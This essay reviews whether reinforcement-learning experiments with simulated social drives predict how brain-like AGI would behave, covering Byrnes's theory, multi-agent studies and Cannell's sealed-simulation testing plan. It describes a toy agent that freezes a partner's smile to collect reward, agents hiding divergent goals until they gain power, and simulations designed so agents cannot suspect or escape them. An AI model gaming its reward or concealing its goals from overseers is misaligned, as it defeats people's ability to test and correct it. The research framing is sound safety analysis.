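# Whether simulation results with current reinforcement-learning algorithms predict how brain-like AGI would behave

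## Brain-like AGI, innate drives and simulated agents

Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that learns and makes decisions by the same principles as the human brain. Some researchers hope to make such a system care about people by giving it innate social drives, such as pleasure at a friend's happiness, like those evolution gave humans. Nobody can build the system yet, so researchers have to test proposed drives in something simpler, usually a small simulated agent, which is a program that moves around a toy world and learns by trial and error.

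Suppose a researcher gives a simulated reinforcement-learning agent a social drive by rewarding it whenever a second simulated creature, its partner, is happy. After some training, the agent reliably fetches food for the partner. This behavior depends partly on the drive and partly on the learner, and a single trial cannot separate the two. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the finding transfers to another kind of learner, for example whether a brain-like AGI with the same drive would also help people.

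### Reinforcement learning

The simulated agents use reinforcement learning (RL). The idea began in psychology with Edward Thorndike's 1898 law of effect, the principle that actions leading to reward become more likely. Machine-learning researchers later turned it into a family of algorithms.

At each time step in these algorithms, the agent receives an observation, such as the positions of the partner and the food, and takes an action, such as moving left or picking something up. The world changes, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The reward function is the fixed code that computes this number. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training changes the policy so that the agent receives more reward.

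Later rewards usually count for less than early ones. In the standard form, which *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* sets out, the agent maximises the expected value of

R(0) + γR(1) + γ²R(2) + γ³R(3) + …

where R(t) is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of its face value. With γ at 0.99 it counts for about 90 per cent. Nothing in the formula limits what the reward can be about. Homeostatic RL, the subject of that paper, rewards an agent for keeping its body's internal states within a narrow range, so that something like hunger does the work that the score does in a game.

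Rewards often arrive long after the actions that led to them. Many RL agents therefore learn a value function, an estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation. If the agent estimates 2 points for standing beside the partner with food in hand, and handing over the food then gives 5, the reward prediction error is 3 points. The agent moves its estimate part of the way towards the outcome. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate rises from 2 to 2.3. Temporal-difference learning, a common refinement, also counts the estimated value of the next situation as part of the outcome. Over many repetitions, this raises the estimate for carrying the food, and then the estimate for picking it up. An actor-critic agent learns both a policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic). When an action turns out better than the critic's estimate, the actor becomes more likely to repeat it.

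In a very small world, the agent can keep its values in a table. Deep reinforcement learning (deep RL) replaces the table with a neural network, whose output depends on many adjustable connection strengths. The learning rule is the procedure that changes those strengths after experience.

A model-free agent acts from trained habits and values alone. A model-based agent also has a world model, which it uses to predict what will happen, including the effects of its own actions, and to compare possible actions before taking one. Suppose an agent has learned to find food in the north corner, then sees someone move it to the south. The model-free agent keeps going north until enough wasted trips have lowered the value of going there. The model-based agent can work out the new route at once, but this takes more computation because it has to search through possible sequences of actions, whereas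 the model-free agent only looks up a stored number. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* relates the two methods to an old distinction in psychology between habitual and planned behaviour.

### The learning and steering parts of the brain

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has applied this vocabulary to the whole brain. *Two subsystems*, a part of his *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* last revised in January 2026, divides the brain into regions that learn from scratch and regions that do not. Byrnes calls the first group the Learning Subsystem. By his account, it makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its output is useless at first and becomes useful through experience. The remainder, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. It contains logic specified by the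 genome, such as when to vomit, what tastes good and how to respond to a looming shadow, and it supplies the Learning Subsystem's reward function.

In this scheme, an innate drive is one term of that reward function. Human and squirrel cortex may run similar learning algorithms, but the two animals learn very different things because a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts, while a human's rewards social standing, among many other things. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) makes the same comparison with the chess program AlphaZero. AlphaZero's reward function checks for checkmate and returns +1 to the winner and −1 to the loser, and the program learns all of its strategy from that reward.

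Byrnes argues that intelligence does not need the social instincts behind compassion, guilt and fairness. His evidence is high-functioning sociopaths, who are not motivated by honour or justice but can understand both well enough to answer questions about them, and can plan and carry out impressive projects. If he is right, a developer could build a capable brain-like AGI with no social drives. Byrnes expects developers to do so by default, because nobody knows how those drives work and leaving them out would not reduce performance. This motivates the search for a drive specification, an exact statement of one or more drives that a programmer could put into code.

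A hardwired circuit that rewards a friend's happiness is hard to design, because concepts such as "friend" form in the learning part of the brain during a lifetime, and the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will hold them. This is a version of what philosophers and cognitive scientists call the symbol grounding problem. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Byrnes proposes a solution that relies on a large set of learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. An essay in the magazine *Asterisk* explains them using laughter. A baby laughs by instinct at mild danger in a safe setting, such as tickling. A predictor learns which patterns of activity in the cortex come before laughter, and with experience it comes to respond to jokes and awkward moments that no hardwired circuit could recognise.

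In rough outline, a decision starts when the cortex produces a thought, such as "I'm going to eat candy right now". Hundreds or thousands of predictors score the thought, predicting, for example, that it will probably lead to sweetness soon and won't lead to pain. The steering part combines these scores with its own information about hunger, pain and so on, and judges whether the thought is good or bad. A good thought persists and can drive action, while a bad one is replaced by another. Byrnes classes this as actor-critic model-based RL. The part that generates thoughts is both the actor and the world model, and the predictor of the overall judgment is the critic.

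Some anatomical evidence supports the division. Chen and Macosko review cell atlases of the mouse brain and find that the hypothalamus, brainstem and neighbouring deep structures have the greatest variety of neuron types, while the cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons but repeat a small set of types. One would expect this if the deep regions held many special-purpose circuits and the cortex held one general-purpose learner. Stimulation studies add further support: exciting particular groups of cells in rodents can produce thirst, itch or something like loneliness, and human patients have reported despair, shame and extreme generosity when surgeons stimulated their midbrain or hypothalamus. These findings don't show how the brain computes a social drive, and the Asterisk essay, though sympathetic to the theory, calls it "far from validated in its details". Many evolutionary psychologists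 also reject the theory's premise because they hold that the cortex contains innate modules of its own.

### Whether the brain does reinforcement learning

Neuroscientists disagree about whether "reinforcement learning" is the right name for what brains do. The evidence for it comes largely from research on dopamine. Schultz (2024), in *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, argues that dopamine neurons in the midbrain signal reward prediction errors, the same quantity that an RL agent uses to correct its values. These neurons fire more when a reward is better than predicted and less when it is worse. Monkeys and rodents also repeat behaviour that leads an experimenter to stimulate these neurons.

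Human behaviour does not always fit model-free RL. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalysed seven datasets from 594 people who had learned by trial and error which of three responses went with each of several items. A model-free RL learner should avoid a wrong response more strongly the more often that response has failed. People did avoid their past errors when they had only two or three items to learn, but with six items they did not in most of the datasets. In two datasets, their late errors were ones they had already made more often than the other wrong response. The model that fitted best combined a fast, forgetful working memory with a slow habit process that strengthened whatever response the person had just made, right or wrong. In simulation, the habit process performed at chance by itself but learned a good policy together with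 working memory, because memory pushed choices towards rewarded responses and habit then strengthened those choices.

*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* gives this partial support. In a task where people chose repeatedly among four options, the program that AI found to describe their behaviour replaced the value of the chosen option with the latest reward, as working memory would, but changed the values of the other three gradually. The results show that behaviour can look like textbook RL when some other process produces it. They don't refute Byrnes's model-based picture, because they come from brief laboratory tasks and Collins's criticism is specifically of model-free RL.

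Eli Sennesh, a neuroscientist, objects to the term itself. According to Byrnes's account of an argument between them, Sennesh dislikes the implications that reward is in the environment, when the brain has to construct it from internal signals, and that animals maximise an exponentially discounted sum like the one above. *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability* (Sennesh and Ramstead, 2025) proposes recasting goals and values as "affective taxis". (In biology, taxis is movement up or down a gradient, as when a bacterium swims towards sugar.) Amitai Shenhav of UC Berkeley similarly argues that people act on the anticipation of feeling better or less bad, and that goals emerge from that, in a talk summarised in Sensorimotor AI's *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis* (2026). One listener, Rosa Cao, asked whether this was RL under a different name.

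Byrnes agrees that the brain does not do RL if RL means the particular algorithms in today's textbooks, not least because reward in the brain can depend on what the animal is thinking (he calls such reward non-behaviorist). He uses the term in the broad sense of Thorndike's law, and adds that AI researchers would certainly call a brain-like algorithm RL if someone published one. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) counts the link between RL and the brain's reward circuits among the great successes of computational neuroscience, but also notes that the brain's reward function changes with life stage and social setting, whereas conventional RL assumes a fixed one.

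Much of this disagreement is about what "reinforcement learning" means. For simulation studies, the narrow sense is the relevant one, because the simulated agents run the textbook algorithms. Even if a brain and a deep RL agent both count as reinforcement learners, they may turn the same drive into different behaviour.

### Why the tests use simulated agents

No one understands the brain's learning algorithm in enough detail to run it on a computer. Byrnes tentatively guesses that superintelligent brain-like AGI will arrive in 5 to 25 years, though he says it could be sooner or later. Humans already run the algorithm, but an experimenter cannot give a child different innate drives and observe the resulting adult. Byrnes considers large language models a poor substitute because they get most of their abilities by imitating human text. He also doubts that they will scale to general intelligence.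 Many AI researchers disagree, and the Asterisk essay points out that if they are right, his model of the brain has little to offer AI safety.

The remaining option is deep RL agents. A programmer can write any drive into their reward function, and they learn from the resulting rewards, so they broadly resemble the brain-like learner. They differ from it in their learning rules, world models, planning and scale.

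A deep RL program typically calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts all of them accordingly, but how the cortex changes its connections is not settled. The brain can also keep learning as it acts, while a typical simulated agent trains for a while and then acts with its connection strengths frozen. A person can think through the likely results of an action they have never tried. Some AI systems for games and robotics also plan with a learned model, but a model of a board game covers very little compared with a person's model of the world, and many simulated agents have no world model at all. Byrnes puts the number of adjustable parameters in the human learning system in the billions or trillions, and they adjust over decades, whereas experiments on social drives use small networks and short training.

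Any of these could change what a drive leads to, and they can be checked one at a time in a small example. An agent shares a toy world with a partner, and its only drive is to see the partner smile. The designer chose smiles because a simple detector can recognize them, but not happiness. The agent can bring the partner food, which takes 10 steps and earns 5 points. It can also perform a hidden sequence of 12 actions that freezes the partner's face in a smile. The agent earns nothing from the sequence until it is complete, then 1 point per step for the frozen face. An episode, which is one run of the world from start to reset, lasts 100 steps. The designer wants the agent to bring food and does not know that the hidden sequence exists.

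## What simulated agents with social drives have done so far

Researchers have trained several agents with social drives, rewarding them for a partner's well-being, for fair shares, for influence over others or for punishing rule-breakers, and compared them with agents that lack the social term in their reward. In most of these experiments, the social term is calculated directly from the simulator's record of every creature's true state. In a few, the agent has to guess the states of others, as a person or a brain-like AGI would.

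### Sharing a partner's hunger

In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) tested a drive close to pleasure at a friend's happiness. They based their set-up on a study of capuchin monkeys, which will pass food through a mesh to a neighbour that has none. In the simplest version, one agent, the Possessor, has all the food. At each step it either eats or passes food to the other agent, the Partner, which cannot act. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy turns low with probability 0.1 at each step, and only food restores it. The episode ends if either agent stays low for ten steps.

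The reward is homeostatic. The agent has a drive D, a number that grows as its energy moves away from the ideal level, and it earns reward when D falls:

reward = β × (D before the step − D after it)

where β is a fixed scaling number. The social version adds the Partner's drive at half weight:

D = D(Possessor) + 0.5 × D(Partner)

In this world, a creature's own drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and about 3 when its energy is low. The Possessor therefore lowers its total drive by about 1.5 when it feeds a hungry Partner, and by about 2.9 when it is hungry and feeds itself.

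Without the coupling, the Possessor rarely passed food, even when it could observe the Partner's energy (the study's "cognitive empathy" condition). With the coupling ("affective empathy"), both creatures stayed alive through long episodes. A coupled Possessor that could not see the Partner's energy passed food very often, apparently as a precaution. One that could see it was more likely to pass food when the Partner needed it.

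Yoshida and Man show from the transition probabilities that eating is always the better choice in this world for an agent with only its own energy to look after. Any competent learner should therefore settle on eating, so the failure of observation alone is unsurprising. Their two larger worlds are more informative. In one, the Possessor has to carry food along a row of five positions to reach the Partner. In the other, both agents move around an open field, and an agent that runs too low on energy or has a random accident cannot move until the other feeds it. A selfish agent in the field might benefit from keeping its partner alive, since the partner could rescue it later. In both worlds, coupled agents learned to help and uncoupled agents did not. However, both agents in the field ran on a single shared network, so each learned alongside a copy of itself.

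In all three worlds, the simulator gave the Possessor's reward function the Partner's exact energy level. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, replaced this with an estimate in the food-sharing world and the row of five positions. Each creature displays an "emotional expression", a set of five numbers that a fixed network computes from its energy. The Possessor learns a decoder that infers its own energy from its own expressions, then applies it to the Partner's expressions. In the row world, pairs survived for an average of 2,812 steps (95 per cent confidence interval ±368) when the Possessor's observations and reward both included the decoded energy, and for 342 steps when only its observations did.

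In a control test, the decoder was left at its random starting values, yet fully coupled pairs in the row world still survived for 1,182 steps (±791), which the authors did not expect. This did not happen in the food-sharing world, and the authors have no firm explanation. A random decoder's output still varies with the Partner's energy, so in some runs it may vary in the right direction by chance. The very wide interval is consistent with this. The trained decoder's task was also easy, because both creatures turn energy into expressions by exactly the same function.

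### Fairness

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, took their drive from behavioural economics. Many people dislike unequal outcomes, whether they are behind or ahead. The researchers turned this into the reward

u = r − α × (how far others are ahead) − β × (how far the agent is ahead)

where r is the agent's own reward from the game. Each bracket is an average over the other players, and a player who is not ahead (or not behind) counts as zero. The comparison uses running totals in which old rewards gradually fade. The authors liken the first penalty to envy and the second to guilt. Their strongest results came with α at 5 and β at 0.05, so being 2 points behind everyone costs an envious agent 10 points, while being 2 points ahead of everyone costs a guilty agent only 0.1.

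Groups of five agents played two games in which each apple is worth 1 point. In Cleanup, apples stop growing unless an agent leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply, which earns no points. In Harvest, apples regrow faster when more apples are nearby, and a patch that agents strip bare never recovers. In both games, an agent can give up 1 point to fine another agent 50 points.

Agents without the drive did badly in both. In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents solved the problem by having two members regularly clear the waste. In Harvest, a single envious agent among five was enough to save the apples, because it fined those who took too many. But envy did not help in Cleanup, and guilt helped only a little in Harvest. Keeping order through envy also lost the group a huge part of its earnings to fines. In a separate test, envious agents pressed a button that destroyed a richer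 player's apples, although they gained nothing by it.

Both drives stopped working when the researchers delayed the social part of the reward. Over-harvesting brings reward immediately but does its damage much later, and these agents were poor at connecting the damage to the harvesting. An immediate penalty for getting ahead, or an immediate fine from an envious neighbour, made up for this weakness. The result therefore partly reflects how these agents learn, since an agent that could foresee the damage might have needed the drives less.

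### Influence over others

A social drive need not refer to anyone's welfare. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for affecting what other agents do:

reward = α × e + β × c

Here e is the reward from the game, c is the agent's influence, and α and β are weights. To calculate c, the program makes two predictions of another agent's next action. The first is based on what the influencer actually did, and the second averages over everything it could have done. The influence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, summed over the other agents. For example, if a single neighbour can turn left or right, and its probability of turning left is 0.9 after the influencer's actual move but 0.5 on average,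 c is about 0.37. If the move makes no difference to the neighbour, c is zero.

Jaques and colleagues built three versions of their agents. In the basic version, an agent reads its neighbour's real policy to calculate its influence. In the second, each agent learns its own model of the others and calculates its influence from that. In the third, agents also send messages and earn the influence reward for those messages. The researchers ran all three versions in Cleanup and Harvest and compared the groups' final scores with those of the inequity-averse agents.

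| Social drive | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, from the others' real policies | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence, through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, from a learned model of others | 392 | 588 |

Every version beat the agents with no social drive, but none beat inequity-averse agents in both games. The version that used a learned model instead of the simulator's ground truth scored much higher in Cleanup and much lower in Harvest, but the two versions also differ in other ways. For example, agents with the learned model are rewarded only for influencing neighbours they can see.

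In one Cleanup group, the influencer learned to move only when there was an apple to fetch, so the others could tell from its movements whether apples had appeared outside their view. A simpler test put one agent in a box that only the other could open. Agents without the influence term opened the box in 0 per cent of trials, and agents with it in 88 per cent. The agent outside was rewarded for changing what the trapped agent did, so this result doesn't show that the drive was a kind of concern for the trapped agent. Jaques and colleagues warn that an agent may be able to influence another in uncooperative ways.

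They also tried a drive that does refer to welfare, by adding a share of everyone else's reward to the agent's own:

reward = own reward + η × (sum of the others' rewards)

The best value of η was 0.85. These groups earned more in total but divided the earnings very unequally. In Cleanup, every group that scored above 20 points had at least one member who scored zero or less.

Group totals can also mislead because a Harvest group scores very well if one member never learns to pick apples, which reduces pressure on the supply. Jaques and colleagues removed such runs from their results, as Hughes's team had done. They had only five runs per setting, each from a different random starting point (seed), so removing even one could change an average noticeably. When they recalculated the scores with a penalty for inequality, the influence agents still outscored their own baselines.

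### Punishing rule-breakers

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, published in 2022, studied how agents learn to enforce norms. Eight agents gather berries in a flat world. One colour of berry is poisonous, but the effect starts only 100 steps later, so an agent has great difficulty working out which berry was to blame. The researchers can declare a colour taboo, and an agent that eats a taboo berry then changes colour in the eyes of the others. Its total reward is

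4 × berries eaten + 15 × marked agents punished − 20 × unmarked agents punished − 35 × punishments received

except that each berry is worth only 1 point once the poison has set in. The 15 points for punishing a marked agent could stand for an innate satisfaction in seeing rule-breakers punished or for some outside payment, and the authors allow for both.

Groups did better with a taboo on the poisonous berry than with no taboo, even after counting the reward lost to punishment. They did better still when the researchers added a second taboo on a harmless berry. This "silly rule" gave the agents more offenders to practise punishing, and that skill carries over from one rule to another. Once agents punished reliably, they learned more quickly to avoid both berries. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), an earlier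 version of the paper, places the advantage in the middle stages of learning. The finding concerns how quickly a group of novices improves, so it may not hold for agents that have finished learning.

The next table shows how each team trained its agents, when the effect failed to appear, and what information the social part of the reward uses. PPO and A3C are standard actor-critic algorithms.

| Study | Learner and training | No effect when | Social reward reads |
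|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshida and Man, 2024 | PPO; memory layer of 16, 32 or 64 units; 25,000, 1 million or 20 million steps; 20 runs | The agent only observed the partner's energy | The partner's true energy |
| Yoshida and Man, 2025 | PPO; memory layer of 16 or 32 units, plus a decoder with 20 hidden units; 25,000 or 1 million steps; 20 runs | Decoded energy entered the observations but not the reward | The agent's own guess |
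| Hughes and colleagues | A3C; 5 agents, each learning from 24 parallel copies | The social reward came late | Every player's true reward |
| Jaques and colleagues | A3C; two layers of 32 units and a memory layer of 128; influence weight phased in over 20 to 350 million steps; 5 runs | The influence term was missing (box test) | The others' true policies, or a learned model of them |
| Köster and colleagues | Actor-critic; 12 agents with separate networks, 8 in each episode | There was no taboo, so punishing never paid | True marks that the simulator puts on offenders |

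### The aintelope project

Unlike these teams, a small group in Hamburg set out to test Byrnes's theory. In 2022 three volunteers (a data scientist, a Python developer and a software engineer) answered Byrnes's call for researchers to reverse-engineer human social instincts with a project named aintelope. They wanted to show that a few simple instincts can produce complex behaviour in a single agent, and to find out whether instincts shorten training. They then planned to study groups and prosocial behaviour, hoping in the best case for agents that behaved as if they valued altruism or honesty. Within a few months they had a toy world, a simple agent and a list of more than 60 candidate instincts. They kept the code private because of its possible impact.

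The work then went slowly. All the members were volunteers until September 2023, when the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds research on new technologies, began funding two of them, Joel Pyykkö and Roland Pihlakas. aintelope's status report on 2023 and early 2024 describes a savanna world, agents with several instincts, hackathons to bring the code closer to Byrnes's framework, and a policy on hazardous information. It mentions experiments on fast learning and alignment but gives no results from them.

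The funded period produced a set of tests for other people's agents. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas 2024, revised late 2025) presents eight main environments on a small grid. Pyykkö co-authored the early versions, and several aintelope members contributed code. In some environments, an agent has to keep its food or water within a healthy range and is penalized for too much as well as too little. In the sharing environment, two agents depend on a single food tile that only one can use at a time, and an agent scores points whenever it lets the other eat.

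Pihlakas tested three off-the-shelf algorithms (PPO, A2C and DQN) and the language model GPT-4o-mini, none of which is brain-like. The three algorithms trained for about a million steps in each of 100 trials, while GPT-4o-mini had a single trial. Most of the trained agents failed at the homeostatic and social tasks. When the layout changed between episodes, DQN agents scored almost 20 at simply collecting food, as good as a set of handwritten rules. Every trained agent scored about −91 or −92 at keeping food within a healthy range, no better than random movement, while the handwritten rules scored 8. In the sharing task, the trained agents scored between −90 and −82, compared with −87 for random movement, 11 for GPT-4o-mini and 42 for the handwritten rules.

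With a fixed layout, the best PPO agents raised their sharing score to about −4, while every A2C agent stayed near −93. This difference is a reason to repeat any such study with more than one algorithm. Averages also hid rare failures. Pihlakas saw DQN agents do well in 95 per cent of trials and fail badly in the other 5 per cent.

These scores contrast with the results of Yoshida and Man, whose agents learned to regulate both their own energy and a partner's. The two set-ups differ in too many ways to say why. For instance, Yoshida and Man reward each movement towards the ideal level, while Pihlakas penalises an agent for being outside the healthy range. At least one of the differences between the set-ups matters a great deal, but neither study isolates it.

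Pihlakas has since moved further from brain-like learners, working with collaborators to test language models on the same principles in text-only tasks without a map. He reports that models with several goals to balance could flip into pursuing one of them without limit. He defends using simple worlds by arguing that when an agent fails in a complicated one, nobody can tell whether it misread the scene or had the wrong goals. He plans to add complexity gradually.

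### What the authors claim about humans and AI

The conclusions in these papers concern human societies and present-day agents, not brain-like AGI. Köster and colleagues go furthest in their claims about humans, offering their result as a reason why every society has rules with no direct benefit. They do not explain where rules come from, because they chose the taboos themselves. In a summary of the paper on DeepMind's website, Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) add that sufficiently realistic simulations might one day test policies such as a tax code. They expect the method to have weaknesses and hope to learn more about when it works.

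Hughes and colleagues believe their results help explain how large-scale cooperation arises and lasts. As support, they point out that people in laboratory games also waste a lot on punishment. They want to build agents that handle social situations as people do, but they concede that their guilt-driven agents are easy to exploit and that each drive's success depends on the task. Jaques and colleagues use comparisons with human reasoning mainly to motivate their design. Their conclusions are about coordination among artificial agents, and they say that whether influence leads to cooperation may depend on the environment.

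Yoshida and Man called their 2024 findings preliminary. In 2025 they concluded that, for agents built to regulate themselves, helping requires some coupling to the partner's state, and their experiments support this. They also called the learned decoder a crucial factor in acquiring prosocial behaviour. Their own control test fits this second claim less well, because pairs with a random decoder survived more than three times as long as pairs without coupling. In the most cautious claim about advanced systems, Pihlakas argues that an agent that fails even once in a large number of test runs may pose a considerable risk in long-term use.

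## The case that the results will carry over

The case for transfer rests on the prediction that AGI will grow out of deep learning, and that deep learning will keep borrowing or rediscovering the brain's methods. If so, today's simulated agents and a future brain-like AGI belong to the same family, and developers can test its early members in simulation, much as carmakers test cars. Jacob Cannell, who blogs about AI and neuroscience while running a startup, gives the fullest version of this argument in his 2022 essay *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*. Beren Millidge, who has studied both fields, reached a related conclusion in 2023 by comparing parts of the brain with parts of current AI systems.

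### Cannell's proposal

Cannell argues that brains already compute about as efficiently as physics allows, so progress in hardware and algorithms has to move towards the brain's design. As evidence, he points to features of successful neural networks that resemble brain mechanisms, and to large networks whose internal representations match those of parts of the cortex. He thought the designs of 2022 would have to change to reach AGI. In his view, transformers, the networks behind large language models, lacked the internal loops that let a person work on one thought for a long time. He expects AGI to be a large network with such loops, whose connections change at both fast and slow speeds, and claims it will resemble the brain in its essentials, though not in its details.

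The agent's first drive is selfish. Cannell calls it empowerment, which is roughly the agent's control over its own future. One measure of it is the mutual information between the agent's actions and its later observations, or how much knowing the actions helps you predict the observations. An agent locked in an empty cell sees the same walls whatever it does, so its empowerment is zero. If it can choose among four doors to four different rooms, it has 2 bits. Cannell thinks a general intelligence probably needs some drive of this kind, because clear rewards to learn from are rarely available. He also calls it obviously dangerous, since an agent with no other drive would accumulate resources and power forever.

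While pursuing empowerment, the agent learns a model of its world, including other agents and what they want. The designer then has to connect the learned representation of others' wishes to the agent's own motivation, which is the symbol grounding problem again. Cannell's solution, "correlation-guided proxy matching", is close to Byrnes's learned predictors. A crude innate circuit fires in roughly the same situations as the learned concept, and this correlation is used to connect the innate circuit to the learned one. A newborn's face detector, for example, responds to little more than a simple smiley face, but that is enough to pick out the much better face-recognition circuits that develop later. Unlike evolution, developers could also train some agents, inspect their networks to find the circuit that represents others' wishes, and install a trimmed copy as the innate circuit of the next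 generation.

The agent should move from selfishness to altruism by the end of its development. Cannell expects the timing to be difficult. An agent that becomes altruistic too soon may learn too little, including about other people, while one that changes too late may already be powerful and selfish. He suggests that the altruistic agent could aim to increase other people's empowerment, so that it wouldn't need to model their values in detail.

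The agents would grow up in sealed simulated worlds, which Cannell calls simboxes. The simplest could be a text adventure game run by a language model. Later ones would resemble *Minecraft*, and the most complex would resemble *The Matrix*, usually in a fantasy setting. The agents would know nothing of computers, so they would lack the concepts needed to suspect that they live in a simulation. Magic would replace technology, both to test their ingenuity and to give them access to dangerous powers. Cannell also wants to avoid religions that promise judgement after death, because an agent that believes in one has a selfish reason to behave well.

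To measure altruism, Cannell defines alignment as the degree to which one agent steers the world in the direction others would steer it if they could. He leaves out the exact mathematics but suggests something like a weighted sum of dot products of the agents' utility functions. For example, if a partner values two possible outcomes at 3 and −1, an agent that values them at 2 and 1 scores 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5. An agent that values them at −1 and 2 scores −5.

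Panels of human judges would score how agents act when their interests conflict with those of others. The judges could also inspect the agents' thoughts. Narrow AI systems would learn to predict the judges' scores, so that developers could evaluate many more cases. The agents would never see the scores, so they could not learn to please the judges. In the last test, one agent has won supreme magical power. It can either give up its own life to revive all the others and empower them permanently, or rule the world forever without them. Developers could also copy the losers out of several finished worlds and ask which world they would prefer to live in.

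Developers would repeat this with many designs, looking for ones that do well on both ability and altruism. They would gradually make the worlds more complex and the agents more capable. The most promising designs would get a full-scale test with agents perhaps slightly beyond human level. Cannell estimates that the method could require as little as one extra training run, the final one outside the simulation, because developers have to do many exploratory runs anyway.

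### Leaving the simulation and growing larger

Two predictions are easy to confuse. One is that a full-scale agent that behaves well in simulation will also behave well outside it. The other is that a small agent's behaviour predicts a large agent's.

The toy world with the smiling partner shows how each can fail. Bringing food ten times earns 50 points in an episode, while the hidden sequence earns 88, because it takes 12 of the 100 steps and then yields 1 point for each remaining step. Even in the same world, a small agent that never finds the sequence will behave differently from a larger one that does. And even a full-scale agent might keep bringing food in a simulation where nothing can freeze a face, then discover how to freeze one in reality.

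Cannell defends the prediction about what happens outside the simulation. He proposes to test whether the behavior of small agents predicts that of large ones, rather than assume it. He hopes that many runs at different levels of complexity will produce "alignment scaling theories" that relate altruism to an agent's ability. The full-scale test would then check the most promising designs directly.

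His account also gives a reason to distrust small trials. Since his agents start out selfish, he expects their altruism scores to fluctuate, especially early in development, and he points out that very altruistic adults may once have been selfish children. On this view, an agent that has trained only briefly may not have reached the stage at which its social drive takes over. In the small experiment closest to his own idea, Franzmeyer and colleagues (2021) trained agents to increase others' empowerment. He says that the experiment proves the basic idea in simple environments, but that it avoided the grounding problem because its agents had no complex learned world model. He also says that its approximations may not work in large environments.

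The released AGI would also usually differ from the tested one in its upbringing, its knowledge and probably its abilities. Cannell would let a few agents out of the simulation with their memories intact if the benefits justified the risk, but in his cost estimate he assumes that developers normally train the released AGI afresh, outside the simulation, using the design that passed the tests. The new agent would learn from real human culture instead of a magical village. Cannell says that what an agent can do depends heavily on what it has learned, and that a genius raised in a village in 400 BCE would at best become a Pythagoras or a Plato.

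### Byrnes's response

Byrnes replied in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), which also includes Cannell's answers. He calls simulation testing an excellent idea and wants developers to start building the software and habits for it now. He agrees with Cannell that AGI will probably use brain-like learning algorithms, though he expects them to differ more from today's deep learning than Cannell does. He also sees no reason why a very different algorithm couldn't be as efficient as the brain. But he would treat the tests as "an extra layer of protection", on top of other reasons to expect a safe AGI.

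Byrnes mainly distinguishes between using a simulation to check a theory and using it to tinker. A developer with a theory of why an agent should turn out kind can work out how the theory might fail and build a simulation to test for those failures. If the developer only adjusts the design until the scores look good, they don't know which differences between the simulation and reality matter. Byrnes regards these as two ends of a scale. Cannell answered that a theory would be ideal but that developers mostly settle for tinkering, which is how deep learning advanced. Byrnes thinks Cannell undersells his own plan, since it contains quite specific ideas about how alignment would work and how it could fail.

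Byrnes worries most that the simulated agents will never have heard of computation, while the released AGI will know all about it. This ignorance makes the simulated agents less likely to escape, but the same training procedure might produce a kind agent in one setting and an unkind one in the other. Cannell replied that being born in 2000 AD rather than 0 AD seems to have made little difference to human alignment. He argued that any useful alignment mechanism should be at least as robust as the human one, and that the simulations could include analogues of technological concepts if necessary.

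The comparison is reasonable, since people raised with modern technology still love their families and help strangers. But Cannell also describes drives that go wrong in new surroundings. He explains pornography as mere images of people triggering the innate circuits for sexual attraction. He also says that proxy matching depends on a critical period in early life, and fails when early experience is too unusual, as when a young animal imprints on the wrong thing. An AGI trained from scratch outside the simulation would go through that critical period in a world where nobody had tested it.

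Byrnes also points out that agents with very different goals can behave alike for a long time. He expects that training one brain-like algorithm with 1,000 different reward functions could produce 1,000 wildly different sets of desires, yet many of the agents might act similarly at first because resources and allies make almost any goal easier to reach. Cannell's final test addresses this well, since an agent with supreme power no longer needs allies and can do what it wants.

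Simulations might still fail to reveal some goals. Byrnes imagines an AGI that wants humanity to have as much power as possible in the future. Such an AGI would dislike people spending their power on friendship or fun, and might one day remove those desires while uploading human minds to computers. Cannell proposes giving the AGI a fixed date or a schedule for people to have their power, together with a learned model of what people want in the short term. Byrnes accepts that a fixed date would remove this problem. However, a simulated world without computers cannot easily include mind uploading, so it could not directly test whether the solution works.

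### Whether simulated worlds are rich enough

In *Blog post review* (2022), a review of Cannell's essay on a personal blog, Bayesian Investor is fairly confident that toy worlds can be rich enough to train a human-level AGI, but suspects that developers could not afford ones realistic enough to test its alignment. A small simulated village would probably expose many kinds of psychopathy, but finding out how an AGI treats people outside its own group would take a larger society. A world with few resources might also make an AGI less ambitious than it would be in ours, so that it looked safer than it was.

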